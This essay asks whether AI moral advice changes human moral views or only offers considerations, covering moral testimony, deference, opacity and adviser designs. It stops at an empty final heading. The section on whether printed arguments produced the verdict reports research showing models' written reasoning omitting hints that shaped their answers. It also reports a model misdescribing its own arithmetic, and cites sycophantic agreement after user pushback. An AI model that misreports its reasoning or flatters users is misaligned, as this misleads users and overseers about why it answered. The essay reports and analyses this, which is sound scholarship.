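# Whether AI moral reasoning can change human moral views or only supply considerations for humans to judge

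## What it means for a machine to change a moral view

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer moral questions for anyone who asks. Can their answers change what people believe, or only give people considerations to judge for themselves? Two bodies of work bear on this question. Philosophers who write about moral testimony ask when it is reasonable to believe a moral claim on someone's word, and psychologists who study persuasion measure what makes people revise their opinions.

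Suppose a woman eats farmed shrimp and thinks it is permissible. She asks an AI system about it and gets the answer that eating farmed shrimp is wrong. A week later, she agrees.

Perhaps the answer gave her new information, such as evidence that shrimp feel pain. (How strong the real evidence is doesn't matter for this example.) She already believed that causing serious pain for a small pleasure is wrong, but had assumed that shrimp couldn't feel pain. She drew the conclusion herself from that belief and the new evidence.

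She may instead have believed the answer because the system gave it. It had been right about her taxes and her daughter's rash, so she thought it was probably right about shrimp. She would have been just as convinced if it had replied only "wrong."

Her opinion may also have drifted without her noticing, through wording and repetition rather than the evidence or any trust in the system. The answer was easy to read, it used "sentient beings" where she would have said "seafood", and the same phrase came up in several later conversations about dinner. If a friend asked why she had changed her mind, she might well give a reason, but it would be one she had found afterwards.

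These look alike from the outside, and she may be wrong about what moved her. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make her give up the new belief. If she returns to her old view on hearing that the research on shrimp pain was fraudulent, her belief depended on the evidence. If she returns to it on hearing that the system gives every second user the opposite answer, her belief depended on trust. If neither discovery moves her, and she has found no other reasons in the meantime, something other than that evidence or trust sustains the belief. The test draws on *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), a paper by the philosopher Robert Howell about an imaginary phone app that answers moral questions. Howell makes the point that relying on someone's word is a matter of what sustains a belief, whatever first prompted it. A person who takes advice, then sees the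 reason behind it and adopts that reason as her own, is no longer relying on the adviser. So the shrimp eater could start out trusting the system and later hold the belief because of the considerations behind its answer.

### The systems, and who asks them

The system in the example is a large language model (LLM). To make one, a company adjusts the billions of numbers in a network until the network predicts well how text continues. The company then trains it further, partly on ratings of its answers, so that its replies are useful and follow the company's rules. The model answers moral questions with the same computation it uses for other requests, such as recipes, rather than by looking up rulings in a list. Researchers can so far trace only part of that computation.

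About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). It is harder to establish how many of them ask about right and wrong. The closest figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which used an automated classifier on conversations from March and April 2026. Among about 639,000 conversations with distinct users, roughly 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. The researchers sorted these into nine domains, one of which was ethics. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76%, so ethics accounted for less than a quarter.

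That probably undercounts moral questions. The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a question about what one owes a sick parent could easily have ended up under relationships or health. They also left out requests for opinions in general terms, so "Should I stop eating shrimp?" would have counted, but "Is it wrong to eat shrimp?" probably would not. The figures do show that people bring such questions to a machine in large numbers, but Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot reveal whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

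### Verdicts, considerations and deference

A *verdict* is a statement that an act or policy is right, wrong, permissible or required, such as "eating farmed shrimp is wrong". A *consideration* is a fact, argument, comparison or principle that bears on a moral question and that a person can weigh for herself, such as "shrimp feel pain" or "you would not treat a mouse like that".

Facts of this sort never settle a moral question alone. The shrimp eater also needs a principle connecting pain with wrongness, and in the example she already held one. If she hadn't, the system could have offered one in its reply, as another consideration for her to accept or reject.

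*Moral testimony* is someone's assertion of a moral claim for others to believe. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, reserves the term "pure" moral testimony for assertions made without reasons, such as the statement that it is wrong to eat animals. The word "someone" fits an LLM poorly, since it is doubtful that a text predictor asserts anything. But the woman reads the reply as an assertion, so she can treat it as testimony.

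*Moral deference* is believing a moral claim because a source asserts it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* (Matheson, 2017) counts a belief as deference only if a person comes to hold it merely because she discovers that someone else does. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) requires only that the source's word have considerable weight as evidence. This looser definition allows for *partial deference*, in which the assertion has some weight among other reasons. Partial deference is probably the usual case, because people who ask a chatbot a moral question usually have opinions already, and the reply usually includes an argument.

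It also matters what a person trusts the adviser for. The shrimp eater might accept the verdict because she thinks the system knows more about crustacean nervous systems than she does. Howell calls this empirical moral deference and finds it generally unproblematic, since the trust concerns facts. She might instead trust the system to work out what follows from values she already holds. Howell's example is a believer whose parents want to know if they were good parents, and who asks a priest whether to lie to them. The believer values both honesty and honouring his parents, and cannot tell which should prevail. Howell calls this derivative deference and is somewhat uneasy about it. He worries most about foundational deference, where a person adopts a value that she did not hold before and that does not follow from any she did hold. The shrimp eater would be deferring in this way if she had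 never thought that an invertebrate's pain counted for anything, and came to think it did on the system's word.

A person can follow an AI adviser's recommendation without changing her moral view. She could give up shrimp to be on the safe side while still doubting that eating it is wrong. Howell separates deference in action from deference in belief with the case of a man who always wears the shirt his wife picks but forms no opinion on whether it looks best.

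The remaining term, *moral understanding*, means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. Hills describes this grasp as a set of abilities. Suppose eating farmed shrimp is wrong because farming them causes serious pain. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion when given the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do both in similar cases. If she hears that a certain farm stuns its shrimp before killing them, or that mussels probably feel nothing, she can work out what follows. If she is told whether eating mussels is wrong, she can say what would explain that verdict.

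On this account, understanding requires truth, so if eating shrimp is permissible, nobody understands why it is wrong. Because the abilities come with practice, an adviser usually cannot pass them on by telling someone the answer.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's account is too narrow to explain why first-hand experience matters. The two accounts differ on what a person lacks when she has only a verdict, but on both, a single correct belief about shrimp falls well short of an ability to judge.

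### Using the adviser's conclusion or the adviser's argument

Governments have taken ethical advice from expert committees for decades, and a distinction from the literature on that practice also applies to machines. Elster (2023), in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, imagines a politician who has to vote on embryonic stem-cell research, is unsure what is right, and consults an expert, who gives him a conclusion and an argument for it. If the politician examines the argument and follows the advice only because he finds the argument sound, he is better informed and the judgement is still his. If he follows the advice at least partly because an expert gave it, the expert's word has itself counted in the decision. Elster thinks this is in tension with democratic equality, since the same advice from an ordinary citizen would have counted for less.

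A reader can usually either use the argument in a chatbot's reply or defer to its conclusion. "It is wrong, because shrimp feel pain and farming causes them a great deal of it" offers both, and nothing in the text determines which she relies on. She may even take the "because" on trust. Jones and Schroeter (2014) defend the idea that a person who learns second-hand why an act is wrong can be properly oriented towards her reasons. If they are right, there is no sharp line between using an argument and deferring. A reader who can repeat that shrimp feel pain has not necessarily weighed that fact, and the abilities Hills describes are a better guide to whether she has than whether the reply included reasons.

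The distinction matters because deference requires a trustworthy source, whereas someone who uses only the argument can learn from a source she does not trust at all. Landes and colleagues even call the character of LLMs irrelevant when people change their minds by evaluating the reasons themselves. This seems right for principles and comparisons, which the woman can test by thinking about them. It does not fully hold for factual claims. She cannot check for herself whether shrimp feel pain, so even when the moral judgement is wholly her own, one of its premises may rest on what the LLM told her. According to Hills, no one disputes that it is fine, other things being equal, to trust a friend on whether animals can suffer. Other things may not be equal with an LLM, so one still has to ask whether it is reliable about crustaceans, as one would with any source of facts.

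The choice between argument and conclusion also requires that the person be able to follow the argument. Elster argues that politicians sometimes cannot follow their experts' arguments, and must then either defer to them or do without their advice.

### Whether the verdict has weight of its own

AI can change moral views by supplying considerations for humans to judge, though people sometimes treat the two as alternatives. The shrimp eater changed her view after judging the evidence of pain that the system gave her. Even a system that only supplied considerations could change many views, if the considerations were good and new to people. It might change none by issuing verdicts without reasons, because nobody believed them.

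What is in dispute lies in the word "only", which denies that the machine's verdict adds anything once the considerations are in. This can be put a little more exactly. Take the woman's confidence that eating shrimp is wrong after she has weighed everything in the reply except the verdict, and compare it with her confidence once she learns the verdict as well:

weight of the verdict = P(wrong | considerations and verdict) − P(wrong | considerations)

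Suppose she starts at 20%, reaches 45% on the evidence about pain, and rises to 60% on learning that the system's verdict is "wrong". The considerations moved her 25 points and the verdict moved her another 15, which is partial deference. If the verdict had left her at 45%, she would have relied on the argument alone. The numbers are invented, and real people do not track their confidence this precisely. The formula by itself also cannot separate trust from influence that she fails to notice, since a confident tone could also produce the extra 15 points.

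A verdict that makes a person more confident need not replace her own thinking. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues this about expert testimony in general. When a person already understands why a claim is true, it argues, an expert's agreement does not reduce that understanding and may protect her from doubts that would have led her to give up a correct view.

Whether verdicts do carry weight of their own is a descriptive question about people's beliefs. Comparing opinions before and after a conversation cannot answer it, because the total shift combines the effects of all the routes. An experiment has to vary one factor at a time, as Landes and colleagues did when they changed the quality of the adviser in one study and the reasons behind its recommendation in another. It also has to record beliefs that don't change. Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise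 in 18% of guidance conversations in which the person pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. A shrimp eater who argues with the first answer may get a more agreeable second one and become more certain that there is nothing wrong with eating shrimp.

Whether verdicts *should* carry weight is a normative question about what would justify changing a moral view, so measuring people's opinions can't settle it. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen takes the central question of the philosophical literature to be whether there is something wrong with holding a moral belief solely because someone else says it is true. Pessimists say there is, often because deference limits understanding. Optimists see no special problem, or stress that relying on others can improve people's decisions.

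What would justify the woman's new belief depends on how she came to hold it. If the evidence about pain changed her mind, it matters whether that evidence is true and supports the conclusion. If she took the verdict on trust, it matters whether the system is reliable about morality and whether it is acceptable to take moral beliefs on trust. If repetition of the phrase "sentient beings" changed her mind, it is hard to see what she could cite in defence of her belief, even if it is correct.

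The descriptive and normative answers can differ in either direction. People might give much weight to the verdicts of a system that is no better than chance on moral questions. They might also ignore a system whose judgement is better than their own, because they dislike taking moral advice from a machine.

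## The argument that opaque reasoning leaves the conclusion to humans

One argument, if it worked, would settle whether a machine's verdict should carry weight without anyone having to measure how good the machine's moral judgement is. It relies on the fact that people can't see how an LLM arrives at its answer:

1. A person holds a moral belief well only if she can see the reasons for it.
2. She cannot see how the system reached its verdict.
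3. So the verdict cannot settle the moral question for her.
4. So she must form her own conclusion.

If this argument is right, the shrimp eater may use what the system tells her about crustaceans, but she should give no weight to its judgment that eating them is wrong until she has found reasons for that judgment herself.

Brand and Nannini (2023) come close to this argument in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, which discusses people who use AI to help them make decisions. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that a person acts as an agent when she knows the reasons for what she does and adopts them as her own. A bank employee acts as an agent if she grants a loan because the applicant earns enough to repay it and she lends only to people who can. If her only reason is that an opaque model recommended the loan, Brand and Nannini think she has become an instrument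 of the system.

Others have raised the same worry about ethical advice. Byrnes and Robinson (2024), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI*, object to proposals to automate ethics consultations in healthcare. They argue that staff who relied on a black box could not explain or justify a treatment decision to patients, colleagues or the people who oversee them. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, warn that an AI ethics assistant could lead users to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. Their example is Flora, who has listened to her friends argue about diet and no longer knows whether to order beef, chicken, salmon or quinoa. If an assistant replied only "quinoa", she could order lunch but would have nothing to add to her friends' argument.

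Brand and Nannini want developers to supply explanations so that the employee can compare the system's reasons with her own principles and then adopt or reject them. They don't conclude that people should disregard the system. Their remedy can work only if a system whose workings are hidden can still give its user reasons, and the numbered argument doesn't account for that possibility.

### Hidden workings and missing arguments

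The word "opaque" can describe a computation or an answer. *Process opacity* means that people cannot inspect or interpret the computation that produced an output. *Argument opacity* means that the reasons for a verdict are missing, or that humans cannot follow them. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes process opacity when it notes that even experts typically do not know how a machine-learning system found a pattern, or what the pattern is. All current LLMs are largely opaque in this sense. Argument opacity varies from one reply to the next. An LLM's verdict that shrimp farming is wrong has argument opacity if the LLM gives no reason, but not if it explains that shrimp feel pain and farming causes them a great deal of it.

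The numbered argument conflates the reasons for a moral belief with the computation behind the AI's reply. To hold her belief well, a person needs to see the facts and principles that make eating shrimp wrong. She cannot see the computation, but even if researchers gave her a complete record of its billions of multiplications, she would be no closer to knowing whether eating shrimp is wrong.

Suppose she receives an unsigned pamphlet about shrimp farming. She doesn't know who wrote it or why, and it could have come from a competitor, such as a company that sells mussels. She can still ask whether its conclusion follows from its premises, whether she accepts its principle about pain, and whether its comparison between shrimp and mice is fair. She will have to check its factual claims elsewhere. Whether the argument is good doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the same is true of an argument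 produced by an LLM.

A source can be useful even when it has no connection to the truth. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) imagine two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, who have a running joke that the statistics in the other's new paper are a mess. When Rahij makes the joke, Sonja knows he isn't serious, but she thinks back over her draft and realises that she did make a mistake. Landes et al. add that she could have learned the same thing from a speech generator whose gibberish happened to sound like the joke.

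They also say this has a limit, because people need some reason to think a source is worth their attention. Sonja will usually laugh the joke off, but she would go back to her data if a colleague trained in statistics asked the same question. An LLM's reputation therefore affects which of its arguments people bother to weigh.

Human reasoning has process opacity too. A friend who tells the shrimp eater that her dinner is wrong cannot trace the events in his brain that led him to think so. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people may be applying a double standard when they demand better explanations from machines than humans can give. If hidden workings disqualified a moral verdict, they would disqualify the friend's as well. A defender of the argument from opacity could accept this and hold that nobody should take anyone's moral verdict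 on trust. That is a serious position, often based on the value of moral understanding, but it doesn't depend on machines being opaque.

### Whether the printed argument produced the verdict

When a friend gives reasons for a moral view, people usually assume that those reasons influenced it. This assumption is riskier with an LLM, which could conclude that an act is wrong through a process that has little to do with the argument it writes. Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the processing that led to the answer.

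Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning that the hint played a part.

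Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced part of a model's computation directly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the one.

Written reasoning was more faithful when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could not use a hint without writing out intermediate steps, its reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. So faithfulness seems to depend on how much the model needs to write out its steps. An LLM can answer a question about shrimp in one word, so the results with easy hints are probably the better guide to moral verdicts. This is an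 extrapolation, since the experiments did not test moral verdicts and newer models may behave differently.

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on how the reader uses the reply. Suppose the shrimp eater mentions that she volunteers at an animal shelter, and because of that remark the model tells her that eating shrimp is wrong, but it gives an argument about pain as its reason. She loses nothing if she weighs the argument herself, because the evidence that shrimp feel pain is just as strong either way. But if she trusts the verdict, she believes it came from weighing the evidence, when the model based it on her apparent sympathies. She would also be mistaken to infer from the quality of the argument that the system will be right about mussels.

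The AI's hidden reasoning affects even a reader who only weighs its arguments, because it influences which considerations the AI presents. A lawyer's brief can likewise contain only sound points and still mislead a judge who reads nothing else. The shrimp eater can assess each argument on its merits without knowing where it came from, but she cannot tell from the reply alone what it leaves out. She can reduce the risk by asking for the best case on the other side or by reading something by a person with different views.

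### Machines that protect sofas

An argument is of no use to someone who can't follow it. The philosopher Regina Rini gives an example in *Raising good robots* (Aeon, April 2017). She begins with AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that some experts took for a mistake, but it won the game. Rini then imagines robots that show moral concern for humans, other robots, most animals and also sofas, which they treat as carefully as people treat babies. When people ask the robots why, the explanation may make no more sense than an explanation of Move 37 would.

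Delacroix (2018) gives a reason to expect something like this in *Taking Turing by surprise?*. She argues that people change their moral views partly through surprises that upset deeply ingrained habits tied to bodily feeling. Computers lack such habits, so she expects the moral outlooks of autonomous machines to grow apart from ours until we probably can't understand them. Current LLMs don't fit this prediction well, because they learn from human writing and mostly offer reasons that people recognise.

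A reasonable person who hears the robots' explanation should first look for something in it that she can use. Perhaps the robots have noticed that people sleep on sofas, or that a widow may treasure the one her husband always sat on. These are good reasons to be careful with some sofas, but they don't make sofas as important as babies. Rini calls a reason intelligible if you can see why someone might find it morally motivating, even if you disagree. The widow's attachment easily meets that standard.

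Suppose the listener asks follow-up questions and still finds nothing intelligible. She then has only the robots' verdict that sofas matter as much as babies, and what she should make of it depends on how often such machines go wrong. Say she starts out thinking that there is one chance in 10,000 that the verdict is true. Say also that the robots would reach it 90% of the time if it were true, and 1% of the time if it were false, through some fault in their training. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

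P(true | verdict) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

The robots' testimony has made the claim about sofas roughly ninety times more probable, but she should still be more than 99% confident that it is false. If the robots would make this mistake only once in a million times, however, the same calculation means she should be about 99% confident that the claim is true. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that she could, in principle, have good grounds to believe a verdict she doesn't understand. For that, she needs to know the robots' error rate, not how they work.

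She could get something like an error rate for Go by counting wins. Rini objects that morality has no agreed score, so nobody could tell whether the robots understood it better than humans or had gone badly wrong. I think that is the right objection to trusting them about sofas, and it would apply equally if people could read every line of their code.

A person who hasn't decided whether the robots are right about sofas can still act sensibly. She loses nothing by not slashing sofas for fun, but rescuing a sofa from a fire before a baby would be monstrous if the robots were mistaken. Rini's own advice is to let such machines hold views that look strange to us, provided they can give intelligible reasons, and to intervene only against obvious and immediate harm. Following this advice doesn't require believing the machines' views.

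### What a bare verdict leaves open

The sofa case also shows a gap between the last two steps of the numbered argument. If a system replies only "wrong", it gives the shrimp eater no considerations to judge. She could trust the verdict, dismiss it, look for reasons of her own, or ask her priest and believe him, and the system's opacity doesn't determine which she should do.

Looking for reasons makes most sense when the verdict is surprising and the system has a good record on related questions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention research which found that professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. A moral verdict given without reasons could likewise draw someone's attention back to a question she had thought settled. But a person who looks for reasons to support an answer will usually find some, even if the answer is wrong, so she should look just as hard for reasons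 against it.

### Trusting what nobody can explain

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out both sides of a dispute about whether clinicians should rely on medical AI they cannot explain. Those who demand explanations argue that without them, clinicians can neither evaluate a recommendation nor justify going against it. Their opponents reply that the recommendation is only one part of a wider assessment, and that clinicians routinely use MRI scans without being able to explain how the scanner works.

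Lithium is a better comparison than MRI, because physicists do understand how the scanner works. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, discusses an objection by Alex John London, who points out that physicians sometimes prescribe lithium although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. Evidence that patients do better on it supports the prescription. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that greater accuracy may similarly make up for a missing explanation when predicting whether treatment is still worthwhile. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, extends this approach to ethics. He argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed a transparent design, which LLMs lack, and proposes ten functional criteria instead, including moral concordance and sensitivity to context.

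Some philosophers object to relying on opaque systems even when they are reliable. Chan argues that a physician who cannot explain a decision to a patient gives less effective and less respectful care. He would allow black boxes only for patients in desperate situations, or as a spellchecker whose results the physician can confirm independently. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong even if its outputs are accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Both objections concern how people treat patients and make decisions. Both could be right even if a reliable system's verdict is good evidence, which is what matters for whether the shrimp eater should believe it.

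The harder problem is that a system can be reliable at something other than what matters to the person it advises. In a case from *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months, until her granddaughter is born. Her doctor thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but he recommends palliative care because an algorithm does, and studies show that its recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than physicians' unaided judgement. The algorithm optimises for quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with its quality. Alice cares about living to a particular date, so a good record by that measure doesn't show that the recommendation is right for her.

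People disagree about how to judge moral verdicts, so it is much less clear what a good track record would be. Knowing how a company trained the system may not help much either. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three leading methods of giving AI systems values: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written set of principles. They argue that none provides sufficient grounds for believing a system's outputs on morally controversial questions.

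This suggests a more modest version of the opacity argument. When people can't check a system's reasoning, they need other evidence that it is reliable, and in ethics that evidence is hard to get. So for now they should be cautious about relying on its verdicts alone. Unlike the original argument, this version would no longer apply if someone found a convincing way to test moral reliability.

### Whether people will judge for themselves

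Both versions concern what people ought to do. The "must" in "she must form her own conclusion" expresses a norm, but readers can easily mistake it for a prediction that humans will continue to make the final judgment.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of security services that use an opaque system to flag possible threats. The system may produce recommendations that its users could not have predicted, but a human decides what to do next and so has a chance to prevent harm. But an officer who approves every flag adds no protection, even though the decision is formally his. A person who asks a chatbot about right and wrong is in the same position. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgements even when it came without an argument.

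## How machines could supply new moral considerations

An *artificial moral adviser* is an AI system meant to help a person reach moral judgements by recommending, informing or questioning. Philosophers were designing such advisers years before ChatGPT appeared, and most of their designs give the user something to consider besides a verdict.

Flora, the diner who cannot choose between beef, chicken, salmon and quinoa, could use several kinds of help. O'Neill and colleagues describe her as missing facts, such as whether fish feel pain and how the chickens lived. She would also like to hear the best arguments for and against vegetarianism, and she has begun to doubt her assumption that ecosystems have only instrumental value. An adviser could widen her deliberation in at least five ways:

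| Help | Input | Operation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying facts | A question, and the values that make some facts relevant | Searching for facts about each option | How the farm kept its chickens |
| Exposing inconsistencies | Her judgements about many cases | Finding principles that fit most of them, and cases that don't fit | Two judgements that seem to conflict |
| Presenting standpoints | A decision and the people or animals it affects | Collecting or reconstructing their points of view | What refusing a meal would mean to the cook |
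| Predicting a better-informed judgement | Her choices in test cases | Modelling the choices, then removing the effects of ignorance, confusion and bias | What she would probably judge under better conditions |
| Proposing new moral claims | Existing claims and arguments | Extending, varying and combining them | A claim she has never considered |

The prediction is a verdict, though it is meant to be her own. The rest are considerations, meaning claims she can examine like any other.

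### Facts, inconsistencies and standpoints

People often fall short of their own values because they lack information. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, give the example of someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know its material or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. Software could look up both. A phone app from the Humane Eating Project already did something similar, finding restaurants that served vegan or vegetarian food or humanely raised meat.

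To find inconsistencies, a system has to know what the person thinks about many cases. O'Neill and colleagues imagine one that searches a user's past judgements for the principles behind them and shows her where she departs from those principles. Flora might learn that she sympathises more with cows than with chickens, and decide that this is a bias. (A system that knows her this well also holds information that a landlord or employer might like to see.)

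Giubilini and Savulescu offer a political example. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. An official who compares these policies has a new discrepancy to explain. She may have a good explanation for malaria, since mosquitoes spread it and confining patients would do little to stop it. A system that reports a conflict may have missed a relevant difference, so its user should check whether the conflict is real.

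Other considerations come from the people a decision affects. Flora's grandmother has made her grilled chicken, and Flora is thinking of refusing it. If she has regretted ignoring a cook's feelings before, the assistant could remind her to think about them now. An early teaching program presented the views of affected people through recorded interviews about Dax Cowart, a badly burned patient who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students heard from Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, and the program kept asking students whether the hospital should have granted his request. An LLM could write a point of view for almost anyone, including people who never gave an interview, but this would be a guess about what they think. Flora can check a guess about her grandmother's views by talking to her, but she can't check a guess about the chicken's that way.

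### An adviser with the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser builds on the *ideal observer* of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analysed moral statements in terms of how an imaginary observer would react to them. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can hold them all in mind at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. No human comes close to this, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer.

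Their adviser would start with the user's moral criteria. Many people have no moral theory, so it could ask what they consider appropriate in various situations and work out rules from the answers. It would then gather the facts relevant to those criteria, recommend the option that fits them best and rank the rest. For a strict utilitarian it would calculate only expected utility, which might be one factor among several for a religious user.

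Unlike Firth's observer, whose reactions are the same whoever is asking, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser gives conditional recommendations, such as "if you care about animal suffering, go to that restaurant." A user who follows them defers only about what her existing values imply, which Howell calls derivative deference. The recommendation gives her no reason to question those values, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that someone whose core values are badly wrong may become worse by acting on them more consistently. The adviser could introduce new values earlier, when it asks for her criteria. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that it might offer a list that includes animal welfare and fair trade, so someone who wanted only a cheap lunch might start to think about how much the restaurant's suppliers earn.

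### What the surgeon would decide if he were rested

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) say they want to build a system that predicts what a kidney transplant surgeon would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. One surgeon told them about being called at 3 a.m. after a donor had died. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

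Researchers first survey the public, doctors and hospital administrators about which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then clarify vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed. New participants check the edited list, which leaves features that people see as relevant, features they see as irrelevant, and features they disagree about. In early results, almost everyone counted urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success as relevant, and the vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents.

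Next, participants choose between pairs of patients whose features pull in different directions, such as a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one who has waited longer. They can also choose to flip a coin, which reveals the differences they consider too small to matter. The researchers need these choices because people are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should weigh. If each of *n* features favours one patient or the other, the features can conflict in

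2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

ways. That is three ways for three features, 511 for ten, and more than half a million for twenty, before anyone varies the size of the differences. So the researchers ask about a small subset that tells them the most.

A machine-learning model then learns to predict each person's choices. The model uses categories that people recognise, so researchers can inspect it and see, for example, that age drives a particular judgement. The effect of one feature can also depend on another. Having many children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if he has a conviction for child abuse.

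The last step corrects the predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias. Researchers measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their choices change. They measure confusion by varying the number of features participants must compare. If someone gives a patient's drinking great weight when comparing nine features but not when comparing three, the complexity may have confused them. To reduce bias, researchers withhold features such as race. They also check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney, since a postal code can stand in for race.

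The surgeon would make a provisional choice and then run the model. If the model's output matched his choice, he could be more confident. If it didn't, he would have a reason to reconsider, and perhaps to consult the ethics committee. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave the decision with him and treat idealised judgements as evidence of what is right rather than as what makes it right.

They haven't tested all of these corrections, and they concede that confusion can be hard to tell from sensitivity to context. Someone who weighs a patient's drinking differently once he knows more about the patient may be muddled, or he may have seen why it matters. Whoever builds the model has to decide which, and the "corrected" judgement depends on that decision. The surgeon would also learn more from knowing which feature explains the disagreement than from knowing only that the model disagrees with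 him. If the model shows that he gave weight to a patient's charm, he has a consideration he can act on.

### Questions instead of recommendations

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI can improve people morally only by making them better at deciding for themselves. He and Deckers had earlier designed a Socratic assistant for this purpose. They objected that a user of Giubilini and Savulescu's system can accept a recommendation without understanding how it follows from her values, so she might decide no better than before if the system broke down.

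The user of the Socratic assistant gives a judgement and her reasons, the assistant replies with questions, and she makes the final judgement. The assistant checks her factual claims against databases, looks for ambiguous words, and tests whether her conclusion follows and whether her principles are consistent. It also draws on debates in moral philosophy and can warn her that she has slept badly or that the room is too hot for careful thought. If the shrimp eater says that killing an animal is fine as long as it isn't intelligent, the assistant might ask whether she would say the same about a human baby.

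Lara and Deckers want the assistant to be free of preset values, whether the designer's or the user's. This seems impossible, partly for reasons they give themselves. They argue that logic alone doesn't show that consistency is good, and that a computer would base its advice on consistency only because someone had programmed it to. An assistant that questions people about contradictions therefore applies a norm its designers chose. Most users would accept that norm, but Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to tell people when their views depart from common sense. This second norm favours conventional opinion, and in 1800 it would have led the assistant to advise many abolitionists to reconsider their views.

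Questioning can also happen before a decision arises. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish preparatory help, such as training Flora to notice how other people feel, from help on the spot, such as giving her a list of arguments while she orders her meal. Training has the advantage that she can still use what she learned when her phone is off.

### Five models and twenty steps

*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes a working moral adviser built from LLMs. It follows *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. A person using this method adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. In the wide version, she also weighs rival principles and the reasons for and against them.

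When a user types in a dilemma, the system generates an intuitive judgement, retrieves relevant ethical principles and checks whether they conflict with that judgement. If there is no conflict, it goes straight to a final review. Otherwise, it looks for alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each candidate judgement. It adopts a judgement if the supporting score exceeds the opposing score by at least 30 points, and otherwise makes further adjustments. The procedure has twenty steps. In the fullest version, five models from different companies respond separately at five of those steps, and one of them combines the responses. That version can also consult a library of ethical principles and an archive of the system's earlier deliberations.

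Kim and Ahn compared four versions on 20 dilemmas, half of them about AI. Each of the five models ran each dilemma five times, for 500 runs per version, and all five models scored the advice. On five-point scales, the fullest version beat a single model working alone by 0.21 points for justifiability and 0.12 for consistency. It scored lower for following the procedure, but the researchers attribute much of that gap to a difference in how they measured it. The two versions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the measures. Dividing the work among specialised agents without adding models brought no significant gain on any measure.

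The same models wrote and scored the advice, which Kim and Ahn call the most serious limitation on interpreting the scores. In an earlier study of the same procedure, human experts rated its steps 3.85 out of 5 on average, while models rated them 4.25. The experiment also doesn't show whether the adviser broadens anyone's deliberation, because Kim and Ahn tested no users and did not measure whether the five models contributed different moral ideas or repeated the same ones.

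### A generator of moral hypotheses

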